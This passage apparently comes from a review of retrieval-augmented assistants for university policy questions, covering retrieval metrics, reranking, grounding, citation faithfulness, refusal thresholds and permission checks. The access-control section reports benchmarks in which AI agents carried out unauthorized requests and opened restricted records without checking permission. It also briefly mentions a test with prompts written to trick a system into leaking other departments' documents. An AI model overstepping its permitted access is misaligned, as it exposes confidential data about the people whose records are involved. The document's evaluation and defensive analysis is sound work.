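The measured retrieval rate also depends on what counts as a hit. *Carolina Guide* (Torkian and Zhou, 2026) describes a policy assistant at the University of South Carolina that retrieved a relevant chunk for 98.9% of 90 questions. An experienced adviser had graded the chunks on a four-point scale. If only "highly relevant" chunks count, the figure falls to 13.3%. Torkian and Zhou attribute the drop to a scarcity of passages that answer a question exhaustively, which is plausible for university policies. But a passage that is merely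 relevant may omit an exception or a date that the generator needs. The collection had only 264 chunks, and the team developed the test questions while tuning the system, so the rate would probably be lower than 98.9% on new questions.

### Hybrid search and the questions used to test it

A common repair for a weak retriever is hybrid search, which runs keyword search and embedding search on the same question and merges the results. The two methods produce scores on different scales, so builders often merge the rankings instead. Reciprocal rank fusion gives each chunk c the score

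score(c) = 1 / (60 + keyword rank) + 1 / (60 + embedding rank)

where 60 is a conventional constant. If clause V.1 ranks first by embeddings and fifth by keywords, it scores 1/61 + 1/65 = 0.032. Now suppose the student types only "certificate deadline?" and the clause falls to 80th by keywords. It then scores 1/61 + 1/140 = 0.024, and a chunk that ranks tenth in both lists overtakes it with 2/70 = 0.029. A poor keyword ranking can therefore push the right chunk out of the top five even when the embedding model had put it first.

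Several universities have tested hybrid search on student questions as well as machine-generated ones. Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, studied a faculty assistant at Warsaw University of Technology. They compared 1,851 questions that a Google tool generated from the faculty's documents with 322 that 89 students supplied in a survey. Mitsakis (2025), in *Leveraging Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Student Support*, made a similar comparison using the informatics studies guide at the Athens University of Economics and Business. At Marburg, Trienes and colleagues took their questions from emails to student support offices.

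| Collection and source of questions | Keyword search | Embeddings | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw, machine-written | – | 85% | 90% |
| Warsaw, students | – | 55% | 53% |
| Athens, machine-written | 81% | 76% | 87% |
| Athens, real-world | 42% | 69% | 56% |
| Marburg, student emails | 37% | – | 50% |

The Warsaw figures are hit rates for the top five results. The others are recall, the share of the relevant passages that appear in the top five. Hybrid search did best on both machine-written sets but did worse than plain embeddings on the real questions at Warsaw and Athens. The Warsaw difference was only three questions out of 165, but hybrid search also took 1.7 times as long there. At Marburg it clearly beat keyword search, though Trienes and colleagues did not report results for embeddings alone.

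Question length probably explains much of the pattern. The Warsaw students' questions averaged 6.8 words, such as "Session end date?", while the machine-written ones averaged 15.7, which gave keyword search more words to match. Kucia and Gawlik acknowledge that people may write less in a survey than they would to a chatbot. *Design and Performance Evaluation of LLM-Based RAG Pipelines for Chatbot Services* (Khasanova and Suh, 2025), a smaller study of graduate admissions at Kongju National University in South Korea, found embeddings better than hybrid search on both kinds of question. The best setup retrieved 72% of the needed context for machine-written questions and 63% for questions developed with international students.

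These results make the São Paulo hit rate hard to interpret, because GPT-4 wrote all the questions in that test. Rewording changed the questions' vocabulary but not their topics, which came from random chunks. Students choose topics very differently. At Warsaw, a quarter of their answerable questions concerned the academic calendar. A program that returned the five most requested pages for every question would have had a hit rate of 54.5%, equal to the best retriever's. Someone would need to know those pages in advance, but a registrar could learn much of this from a few weeks of questions and then check the pages by hand.

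At Marburg, links made by staff also helped more than any general search method. They had linked 36 questions to web pages, and matching each email to one of these questions, combined with keyword search, raised recall from 50% to 77%.

### Questions with no answer in the collection

Of the 322 student questions at Warsaw, 157 had no page that could answer them. They needed personal details or live data, or were too vague. The São Paulo test set had no such questions. To include them, let a be the share of questions that the collection can answer:

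overall score = a × [h × (score after a hit) + (1 − h) × (score after a miss)] + (1 − a) × (score when there is no answer)

At Warsaw, a was 0.51 and h was at most 0.545, so the retriever found the right page for at most 28% of the students' questions. For about half of the questions, the best response was to ask for more detail, decline, or refer the student to a person or a live source.

A retriever can lower this last term by returning five plausible passages when nothing in the collection is relevant. Trienes and colleagues tested this on 19 unanswerable questions by replacing the retriever's output with the correct result, which was no documents. The share of correct refusals by Gemma 3, a Google model with 27 billion weights, rose from 68% to 93%. On 76 answerable questions, perfect retrieval barely changed the average quality score. The irrelevant passages apparently did most of their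 harm by leading the generator to answer questions it should have declined.

### Reranking

A retriever computes chunk vectors before the user asks a question, which makes search fast but rather crude. A reranker is a second model that reads the question together with each candidate passage and re-sorts the candidates. Because it has to run on every candidate after the user asks, builders apply it only to the top 10 to 50 or so. The reranker can't recover a passage that the first search left out.

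In *hoBIT*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a reranker on 1,800 questions for an advising assistant at Korea University. Hybrid search alone placed the right source in the top 50 results for 70% of questions and in the top ten for 15%. Reranking raised the top-ten figure to 32% but left the top-50 figure unchanged.

The gains from reranking vary widely between systems. In *Evaluating Hybrid Retrieval Augmented Generation using Dynamic Test Sets* (2025), which used 200 machine-written questions, reranking raised a ranking score from 0.523 to 0.797 and cut refusals from 17% to 3.5%. It also raised the average time per question from 1.74 seconds to 84, which is too slow for a student asking about a deadline. Kim and colleagues used a smaller reranker that added about 0.3 seconds. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Reliable Interpretation of Radio Regulations* (2025), which used multiple-choice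 questions, reranking added about one point of accuracy but took 1.5 times as much computing time, and the developers left it off by default.

Rerankers can also make a good retriever worse. The next table gives the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average across queries of 1 divided by the position of the first correct passage. The score is 1 if the correct passage always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

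| First search | Before reranking | After reranking |
|---|---|---|
| Marburg, keywords and embeddings | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Marburg, keywords and staff-written questions | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Korea University, keywords and embeddings | 0.061 | 0.111 |
| Korea University, search by student profile | 0.593 | 0.420 |

In both cases the reranker improved a mediocre ranking and made a good one worse. The Korean search uses an index that records which students each chunk applies to. The off-the-shelf reranker wasn't trained on those records, so it moved up passages that matched the wording of a question but suited it less well. At Marburg it overrode links that staff had made by hand. Even in the first row, where the ranking improved, recall in the top five pages fell from 50% to 48%.

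### When the generator is the weaker part

With better retrievers, the generator can become the main source of errors. In one test, Kim and colleagues gave the assistant each student's full profile, and the right source appeared in the top ten results for 98% of questions. Two language models graded the answers on whether they were both correct and supported by the right sources, and the score was still only 0.68 out of 1. When the assistant had to ask for the profile instead, it found the right source 78% of the time and scored 0.63. The 20-point improvement in retrieval therefore raised the answer score by only 0.05. Switching the generator from GPT-4o mini to EXAONE 3.5, a smaller model specialised in Korean, raised the score from 0.68 to 0.71 with no change to the index.

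The Bursa assistant had nearly the opposite problem to the São Paulo one. In five tests by Bilgin and colleagues, it retrieved 85–97% of the information needed, but its answers scored only 0.50–0.65 for correctness. That score appears to be the share of answers in which a language model found no unsupported claim, so it may penalize true statements missing from the retrieved text. Still, the team's reading of the bad answers points to the generator. It sometimes invented plausible dates or merged conditions from two articles into a rule that neither contained, and a new embedding model would not have fixed either fault.

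Farinas and colleagues isolated the generator in a cleaner way, by giving seven models exactly the same retrieved chunks. GPT-5.4 graded the answers from 0 to 2 for support in the documents and for correctness, and the team averaged the two:

| Generator | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.83 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion weights | 1.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.75 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.64 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | 1.60 |
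| Command R7B | 1.58 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 1.17 |

Scores varied by about 0.08 between runs, so the top three models are effectively tied. GPT-5.4 graded its own answers, but two judges from other companies also ranked it first. A model that a university can run on its own machines scored within 0.07 of the best, and only the smallest model was clearly unsuitable. When rules are short and retrieval is mostly good, the choice among capable generators therefore matters less than it did when models had to answer from memory.

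Few teams have measured accuracy in actual use. Nguyen-Duc, Vu Manh and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent RAG for Real-World University Admissions Counseling*, ran an assistant for two weeks at the University of Transport Technology in Hanoi. They checked all 6,079 exchanges by hand and judged 92% of the answers correct. In an earlier test on 100 questions, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.67 for a language model alone, 0.87 with retrieval and reranking, and 0.91 with hybrid search. The assistant also used separate programs to calculate admission scores and recommend courses, and the team published no hit rate, so nobody can tell how much of the 92% came from retrieval. The 92% is still far above the best overall score in the São Paulo experiment, 22.04, which suggests that the low scores there reflected old components and hard grading more than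 a limit of the modular design.

### Good parts that do not fit together

Critics of modular systems can reply that combining the best retriever with the best generator may not produce the best assistant. Even when the retriever finds the right chunk, the answer score depends on the other chunks in the prompt, so a change that raises the hit rate can make it harder to generate a good answer. Builders who optimize each part on its own metric may never notice this. For example, the Korean reranker improved ordinary hybrid search but lowered the complete assistant's answer score from 0.625 to 0.596. At the Higher School of Economics, fine-tuning the generator made its answers from retrieved documents more accurate on facts in general but slightly less accurate on dates and other precise data.

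The objection is correct, but it doesn't follow that the parts should be trained together. In the comparison by Lawton and colleagues, joint training gained at most one point over separate training. Builders can get some of the same benefit by choosing the combination of parts that gives the best final answers. A university with four retrievers and three generators, for example, can test all 12 combinations on the same questions, then use the hit rate to find out why some did worse.

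Torkian and Zhou say they chose a design they could inspect over one optimized end to end. With 90 test questions, a university can identify a bad retriever but can't reliably choose between two good ones. Torkian and Zhou's standard retriever succeeded on 89 of 90 questions, and a version without one of its ranking steps succeeded on 87. They estimate that they would need about 600 questions to detect differences of that size reliably.

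Larger tests usually rely on automatic grading, which can hide the difference a builder is looking for. Farinas and colleagues compared the compressed 3-billion-weight model in their app with a full-precision version hosted elsewhere. Three human graders scored the compressed model 1.24 out of 2 for correctness and the full-precision version 1.43, but GPT-5.4's scores rose by only about 0.04 because it had scored the compressed model too high. GPT-4, in contrast, gave much lower scores than the human graders in São Paulo. Since it is hard to predict whether automatic grades will be too high or too low, people should grade at least a sample of answers from each combination before a university picks one.

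## Whether answers follow the retrieved text and can be checked against it

gov.br's guide recommends RAG partly because people can trace an answer back to its source document. Building the retriever and generator separately makes some of this possible, since the builders can log exactly which chunks went into each prompt. But the log records only what the generator received. The answer may still contradict those chunks or go beyond them, and a student who sees a deadline with a link under it can't tell without reading the source.

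### Grounding, truth and citation

An answer is grounded if the supplied passages support every claim in it. A grounded answer can still be false if the passages are out of date, and an answer can be true even when the passages don't fully support it. A grounded answer can also have wrong citations, because the generator may cite one passage for a claim that only another passage supports.

Suppose USP has shortened the English deadline for master's students to six months, but the index still contains the 12-month clause. The generator receives that clause as passage 1 and the language centre's opening hours as passage 2.

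| Answer | Grounded | True | Citation supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months, citing passage 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 12 months, citing passage 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Six months, citing passage 1 | No | Yes | No |
| Six months, with no citation | No | Yes | – |

A student is least likely to catch the error in the first row, because the cited passage confirms the wrong deadline.

A cited passage may support a claim without having played any part in producing it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the document was retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. A generator can produce "12 months" from its weights and cite whichever passage contains those words. This doesn't harm the student as long as the weights and the passage agree, but it matters to the builders because replacing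 a document won't change an answer that comes from the weights. The part of the São Paulo argument about upkeep therefore depends on answers coming from the documents.

### How a generator departs from its passages

A generator can depart from the supplied text even when the retriever has found the right passage. Suppose a clause gives master's students six months to prove their English, but the model was trained on text containing an older 12-month rule. The generator may answer "12 months", based on its training instead of the passage.

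The generator can also merge two passages. If one clause gives master's students 12 months and another requires doctoral students to sit the university's own exam, the generated answer may be that a master's student must sit that exam within 12 months. Bilgin and colleagues saw such errors at Bursa.

Dropping a condition is harder to notice, because the rest of the answer looks familiar. If "Full-time students may apply for the housing grant" becomes "Students may apply for the housing grant", a part-time student may apply for a grant they can't get. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) reports a real case in a legal research tool. US federal rules admit a dying person's statement as evidence only in homicide prosecutions and civil cases, but the tool wrote that the rule could in theory apply to any case. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking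 charity Full Fact found that several general chatbots made similar errors, presenting rules from one part of the UK as if they applied in all four nations.

Finally, the generator can add details that are missing from the retrieved text. The rule "Applicants must submit proof of family income" contains no date, but a student who asks for one may get "by 31 March", since such rules often have a deadline in spring. Another legal tool that Magesh and colleagues tested cited a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that doesn't exist.

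### When memory and text disagree

Researchers have studied conflicts with the model's memory more than the other errors. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes conflicts between the supplied text and the model's memory, conflicts among the supplied passages, and inconsistencies within the memory. All three can arise over a single deadline. The weights may contain the old rule, the index may hold both versions, and the training text may have included different deadlines from several programmes.

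Experiments give different results on how often models follow retrieved text that contradicts what they learned in training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two studies. In the first, from 2021, researchers swapped a name in the passage, and models kept their own answer 47% of the time. In the second, from 2024, the passages were fluent and written to contradict the model, and models followed them 96% of the time. *Three Regimes* attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. A university resolution is coherent text, so a generator that receives only the current version should usually follow it. When given several sources, models tend to favour text that confirms what they learned in training. An outdated clause left in the index is therefore more likely to mislead a model that has also memorized it.

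Newer models can rely too much on the text they are given. *Three Regimes* cites a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on questions that called for the model's own knowledge. The model's accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the prompt contained plausible text that contradicted that knowledge. *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) argues that current methods for handling such conflicts still lean towards either the text or the model's memory. Builders of an assistant for institutional rules want a bias towards the text, but that bias also means the generator readily repeats an outdated clause.

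Rules that change may be a particular problem. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) describes experiments on how easily supplied text changes a model's answer. The best predictor that the text would fail to do so was whether the fact was changeable or disputed, which mattered more than how well known it was. Training text probably contains several answers to such questions, which makes the model's learned answer unstable but no easier to override.

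Some attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, seem to promote the supplied text, while others seem to promote memorized facts. *Memory vs. Context?* reports that these heads can swap roles when the conflict between the text and the memorized facts changes slightly, so builders can't simply switch off the model's memory by disabling one set of heads.

### Whether the passages are enough to answer

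If the passages don't contain the answer, the generator should decline or ask for more information. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, distinguish this case from one in which the generator has all the information it needs but still answers incorrectly. They call the context sufficient if it supports some plausible, definite answer. A program can apply this test without a reference answer, so an assistant could use it on live questions.

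Context can be sufficient without being true. An outdated clause that gives a period of 12 months is sufficient because it supports a definite answer. If one clause gives 12 months and another gives six, and nothing shows which applies, the context is insufficient.

Joren and colleagues had people label 115 difficult questions and their passages this way, then sorted each model's answers:

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: declined | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: declined | Insufficient: wrong |
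|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion weights | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

These models are from mid-2024, and the exact rates are out of date. But all four gave some wrong answers even when the prompt contained enough information, which still explains why better retrieval can't remove every error.

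Joren and colleagues also report that models decline fewer questions when given documents, and suggest that any added text may make a model more confident. Claude's share of declined questions fell from 84.1% to 52%, Gemini's from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. But these figures appear to come from FreshQA, a set of time-sensitive questions, where the documents were sufficient for 77.4% of the questions. An assistant that declined only when the documents were insufficient would have declined 22.6%, so most of the fall could be due to the documents supplying the answers. The wrong answers in the right-hand column of the table are better evidence of overconfidence.

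On larger question sets, the stronger models answered 35–62% of questions correctly even when the context was insufficient, often because they had memorized the answer. Those questions concerned films, sports and other subjects widely covered on the web. A model is much less likely to have memorized the language requirement of one graduate programme, so a university's assistant would lose fewer correct answers by declining when the passages are insufficient.

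### What a citation shows

Wallat and colleagues tested whether a model chooses citations for their content or just matches words. They used Command R+, which Cohere trained to write answers with citations. The model first answered questions from Natural Questions using five retrieved passages. The researchers then took a short statement that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", appended it to a different document without any supporting context, and asked the question again with the altered document in the prompt.

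When the new answer repeated the same statement, the model cited the altered document in 12% of cases if it was a random document, 57% if it was relevant to the question but not previously cited, and 55% if the model had previously cited it for something else.

The paper's abstract presents this as up to 57% of citations being unfaithful, which is a broader claim than the experiment supports. The experiment measured how often planting a phrase in a document led the model to cite it, and ordinary documents don't contain planted phrases. A relevant document with the right phrase at the end might also look like real support. The experiment covered one model, which wrote its answer first without citations and then again with them, and this seems likely to encourage word matching. The result does show that a citation alone is weak evidence of where an answer came from.

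Some systems write the answer first and then run a separate search for supporting documents. Wallat and colleagues call these citations unfaithful by design, since they can't have influenced the answer. The citations can still help a reader check the answer.

Builders can test more directly whether an answer depends on the document by changing the document. A university could replace "12 months" with "11 months" in a test copy of its index and ask about the deadline again. If the assistant still answers "12 months" and no other passage contains that figure, the answer came from the model's weights. Repeating this for 50 important rules would take an afternoon and show whether the assistant will follow the next real amendment.

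Most recent tests cover research agents, which search the web and write long reports with links. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) compared 14 models. For the strongest models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to relevant pages, but factual accuracy against those pages was only 39–77%. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 test in which the cited page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. On DRACO, a newer set of 100 tasks taken from real use, the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

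These tests use different questions and grading, so the percentages aren't comparable. A university assistant also has an easier task, because it usually answers with one or two claims from a few passages. Its software can prevent invented links by accepting only the identifiers of passages in the prompt, but it's harder to guarantee that the cited passage supports the claim.

### Legal research tools in spring 2024

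Magesh and colleagues ran the best-known test of commercial legal retrieval systems, published as a preprint in 2024 and in final form in 2025. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters had told customers that its products avoided invented answers. The team registered 202 questions in advance, ran them between March and May 2024, and graded the answers by hand. An independent grader agreed with the original grade on 85.4% of a sample of 48 answers.

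An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. This standard is stricter than grounding, because an answer that accurately repeated an overruled case also counted as hallucinated. Incomplete answers were refusals or correct answers without citations. The last three columns give each cause's share of a tool's hallucinated answers, and one answer could have several causes.

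| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Poor retrieval | Inapplicable source | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 47% | 38% | 28% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 20% | 23% | 61% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | About 20% | 62% | About 17% | 34% | 34% | 49% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without documents. But Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI left more questions unanswered, and their direct answers weren't significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

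The causes of these errors support premise 4's claim about control. Poor retrieval contributed to nearly half of the errors in Lexis+ AI, whereas Westlaw's tool often retrieved useful documents but misstated their contents. A better retriever would probably help Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw's tool. Magesh and colleagues could identify these causes from outside the companies because the tools listed the documents they had retrieved. The researchers couldn't see which excerpts the generator received, so they couldn't attribute some errors to a single component.

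A reader who only glanced at the source would have missed several errors. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited a real case that discussed it, but the court in that case had struck the law down. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without a citation. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software added citations in a second pass and left out cases flagged as bad law, which would have removed citations from the claims that most needed checking.

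Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they contained more claims that could be wrong. A student who asks for a deadline needs a one-sentence answer and any conditions that apply.

The questions were deliberately difficult, so the rates are not estimates for everyday legal work. The products have also changed, and LexisNexis released a second version soon after the test. The results refute the vendors' 2024 claims that retrieval had eliminated hallucination, but a law firm can't use them to judge how reliable its current software is.

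### Naming a source without supplying it

A model that can name the right source may not be able to report what it contains. In May 2026, Tyagi, Blagg and Gutierrez published results from the Urban Institute's tests of models on questions about public education and workforce data. They report that the models explained concepts well and could often describe where to find data. The models' answers were much worse when a question required a particular figure, such as enrolment at one school or earnings after one programme, and worse still when the task was to write code or produce another artifact. The team's October follow-up, *Improving How LLMs Handle Education and Workforce Pathway Data* (2026), evaluates changes intended to make such data easier for AI to use.

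A US government pilot published in the same month connected models directly to federal data through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking models to outside tools and databases. According to Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues (2026), in *USDC Fellows publish report on using AI to access federal open data*, this improved the accuracy of data retrieval by 95%. The studies used different questions, so they aren't a controlled comparison, but they fit the simple explanation that a model needs the relevant figures in its prompt and that naming a source doesn't supply them. A university that writes "answer according to the graduate regulations" in its prompt should still retrieve the regulation.

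### Quoting the passage

The simplest remedy is to make the generator copy the sentence that supports its answer. It returns the quotation with the chunk's identifier, and an ordinary program searches the chunk for that exact text and blocks the answer if there is no match. This reliably catches invented clauses and lets a student compare the answer with one sentence instead of a 40-page regulation.

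A genuine quotation can still mislead. Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognized players' "full intellectual property protection" for things they made in the online game Second Life. Those words appear in the case, but the court was describing what the defendant had announced. An assistant could also correctly quote "Students may apply until 30 June" but omit the next article, which excludes anyone who already has a grant. Quotation protects against invented text much better than against missing conditions or outdated sources.

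### Checking each claim with a second model

A second model can check the answer against the passages before the student sees it. The software splits the answer into separate claims, and the checker estimates the probability that each claim is supported by its cited passage. If a claim is unsupported, the software removes it, asks for a new answer or declines to answer. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) notes that small specialized checkers such as MiniCheck and HHEM match large models at judging whether a passage supports a claim, and cost much less to run.

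Suppose a generator makes 1,000 claims and 100 of them are unsupported. A checker that catches 80% of the unsupported claims and wrongly rejects 5% of the supported ones would leave 20 unsupported claims among 875. The error rate falls from 10% to 2.3%, but the checker also removes 45 supported claims. If errors are independent and each answer has four claims, the share of answers with at least one unsupported claim falls from 34% to about 9%. These rates are invented, and in practice the errors are probably not independent, since a confusing regulation can cause errors in both the generator and the checker.

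A checker also needs to test whether the answer is useful. "The regulations contain rules about English" is fully grounded but doesn't help a student who needs to know what those rules are. FACTS Grounding, a benchmark described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), tests long answers based on documents of up to 32,000 tokens. Its judges first disqualify answers that don't address the request, then assess the grounding of the rest. *Thomson* (2026) explains that this stops models from scoring well with minimal answers.

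Checking claims one by one is a poor way to find omissions. If an exception is in another article, the cited passage may fully support an answer that leaves it out. The checker would need to read the surrounding articles and look for conditions missing from the answer.

### Declining below a threshold

An assistant can also refuse to answer when the passages look insufficient. The effect of doing so can be calculated from the percentages for Joren and colleagues' 115 labelled questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 88 questions and got 58 right (66%). Had it declined every question with insufficient context, it would have answered 62 and got 53 right (85%), losing five correct answers and avoiding 21 wrong ones. Under the same rule, GPT-4o would have lost 12 correct answers and avoided eight wrong ones. Both calculations assume perfect labels, but the best automatic labeller was 93% accurate.

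Because a strict rule can discard good answers, Joren and colleagues used a small statistical model to combine the sufficiency label and the language model's confidence in its answer into a single score. The system declined to answer if the score was too low. Among the answers it gave, the share that were correct was 2–10% higher than when using confidence alone, depending on the model and the question set. There was no improvement for Gemma on Musique, a set of questions that require combining several facts.

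Training the generator itself to decline worked badly. The team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 2,000 Musique examples, replacing the answers with "I don't know" in 400 examples that had insufficient context. The model then declined 2.2% of questions, down from 11.8% before fine-tuning, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. Fine-tuning apparently taught it to give short, definite answers more than it taught it to decline. A separate check avoids this side effect, and builders can adjust its threshold without retraining.

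Where to set the threshold depends on the harm of a wrong answer. If a correct answer is worth 1, a refusal is worth 0 and a wrong answer costs c, then answering is worthwhile when the probability p of being correct satisfies

p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c / (1 + c)

A wrong answer about library hours might do as much harm as a correct one does good (c = 1), so the assistant should answer if it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong answer about financial aid does 19 times as much harm as a correct one does good, the threshold is 95%. These thresholds only work if the score is calibrated, so that about 95% of answers with a score of 0.95 are correct. Testing that requires a few hundred graded answers for each type of question. For the most consequential questions, staff can approve answers in advance.

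Better retrieval helps here as well. At Marburg, the same generator correctly declined more often once its prompt no longer contained irrelevant passages.

### What a closed-book model can offer instead

A closed-book model can decline when it is unsure, and benchmarks can reward it for doing so. *Thomson* describes SimpleQA Verified, which tests recall of short facts without documents and grades every response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The final score, F1, combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. A model that attempts 60 of 100 questions and gets 48 right scores

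2 × 0.48 × 0.80 / (0.48 + 0.80) = 0.60

If it attempted all 100 and got 55 right, it would score only 0.55.

General-purpose models don't reliably decline to answer questions about public rules when they lack the information. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, checked leading models' answers to more than 22,000 generated questions, such as how to apply for a welfare benefit, against official gov.uk information. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that the models rarely responded that they didn't know.

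Builders can also ask a closed-book model the same question several times and measure how much the answers differ in meaning. Disagreement is a useful sign that the model's memory is unstable, but a model that has thoroughly memorized the old deadline will give it consistently. Readers can inspect the fragment that RING writes out before answering, but somebody still has to compare it with the original document.

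## Confidential records, deletion and control over what the assistant can say

An answer can follow its source, cite it correctly and still breach confidentiality if the person asking had no right to see the source. Kuratomi and colleagues avoided this problem because their whole knowledge base was public. But answering a student who asks "Has my grant application been approved?" requires a confidential file. A university therefore has to control who can see each record, make sure deleted records are really gone, prevent leaks, and decide which subjects the assistant covers and how it words its answers. None of these requirements is mentioned in Premise 4, despite its promise of "greater control".

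### Checking permissions before the search

A retriever ranks passages by relevance, and another student's file may be highly relevant. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, therefore add a second condition. For a question q from user u, the system should return only

{ d in D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit }

where D is the collection, θ is a relevance threshold and P is the institution's access policy. Suppose a student and an aid officer both ask what income applicants for the housing grant declared. The officer's prompt will contain passages from the files, and the student's will contain only the published income rule. Both can use the same generator.

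Arceo and Narsing, of the software company Red Hat, tested this on 300 synthetic documents belonging to three departments. In each of 300 questions, a member of one department asked for another's documents. Without a permission check, 98–100% of the questions returned at least one forbidden passage, and with the check none did. The 98–100% figure is not a leak rate for ordinary use, because every question asked for forbidden material. The check added about 19 milliseconds. It also stopped all 90 prompts written to trick the system into revealing other departments' documents, because the server applies the policy whatever the prompt contains.

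The permission check should be part of the search. If the system first fetches the 25 most relevant passages and then drops the forbidden ones, a student whose question resembles other people's files may get nothing. When Arceo and Narsing filtered after searching, the share of relevant passages that reached the top five fell from 100% in a collection of 100 passages to 10% with 1,000 and 0.2% with 50,000. They seem to have used artificial vectors that were very similar across departments, so a real collection would probably lose fewer relevant passages.

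Late filtering may also be less secure. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 papers on protecting RAG systems, cites a test in which late filtering exposed unauthorized text in 86.1% of queries. According to *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), the argument behind that test is that the permission check must come before any component that uses machine learning. Arceo and Narsing, by contrast, consider late filtering secure and object only to the missing results. The sources seem to disagree about whether text counts as exposed when another program reads it or only when the user does. If an outside company runs the reranker, forbidden text leaves the university even though no student sees it.

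Programmers can also forget the check. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) points out that n tools querying m tables give up to n × m places to leave out the permission condition. With six tools and ten tables, that is up to 60 places, and an omission produces no error message. A rule inside the database covers every query. Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, kept vectors, documents and permissions in one database and eliminated leaks between customers in a test with 50,000 documents. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, only 2 of 1,000 queries (0.2%) leaked before this change, but even two leaks are too many if the passages contain family incomes.

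Permission labels should come from the institution's own records. The survey describes a filter that used AI to judge what each role may see. Its F1 score was 0.89, compared with 0.93 to 0.94 for a simple fixed filter.

Some permissions cover only part of a document. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) separates checks on the person a question concerns, the area of data and the individual field. A student may be allowed to see her own grant application but not her neighbour's, and perhaps not the assessor's private notes on her application. The paper recommends making all these checks outside the language model.

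Tests of search agents support that advice. *SudoBench* (2026) gives models pairs of requests, one authorized and one not. When the prompt did not include who was authorized to do what, models carried out both requests in 55.2% of pairs and neither in 34.4%. Adding that information helped, but Grok 4.20 still refused only 32% of unauthorized requests while completing 79% of authorized ones. In *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), agents often opened a restricted record before checking whether they were allowed to. With a checklist of what to verify, every model got 97.2–100% of those tasks right. Current models can apply a permission rule, but they don't reliably look for one, so the database itself should reject unauthorized requests.

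Permission checks can't stop a model from combining passages that a user is allowed to see. If a permitted report shows that one foreign student in a programme received a hardship grant, and a permitted class list shows only one foreign student, the assistant can name the recipient. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) therefore argues that checking identity before retrieval is no longer enough. With statistics, people usually address this problem by leaving out very small groups before publishing the report.

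### Why shared weights can't tell users apart

A closed-book model uses the same weights for everyone. Builders can add "this user is a student" to the prompt, but then confidentiality depends on the model following instructions. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, a position paper from Microsoft, propose a stricter rule. People may use a fine-tuned model only if they have permission to read every document in its training data. If A(d) is the set of people who may read document d, a model trained on the documents T may go to

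users(T) = ⋂ A(d), over all d in T

Adding a document to a model's training data can leave the group of people permitted to use the model unchanged or shrink that group. Suppose 40 aid officers may read ordinary applications but only six may read appeals. Adding a single appeal reduces the model's permitted users from 40 to six.

Personal files are the extreme case, because two students who may each read only their own file can't share a model trained on both. USP would need a separate model for each of its 97,000 students, or one shared model trained only on documents that everybody may read. Bhatt and colleagues call a model per user prohibitively expensive. Microsoft's Copilot Tuning, a product for fine-tuning models on company documents, uses a version of their method to look for a large set of documents that many people may all read.

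Builders can also give each access level its own LoRA adapter. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) describes AdapterSwap, which selects and combines adapters when a question arrives. For ten independent permissions, this method needs only ten adapters, rather than one for each of the 1,024 possible combinations. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) describes adapters that respond only to a valid key. The models worked about as well as unprotected ones when given the right key, and leaked much less personal data when given a wrong one.

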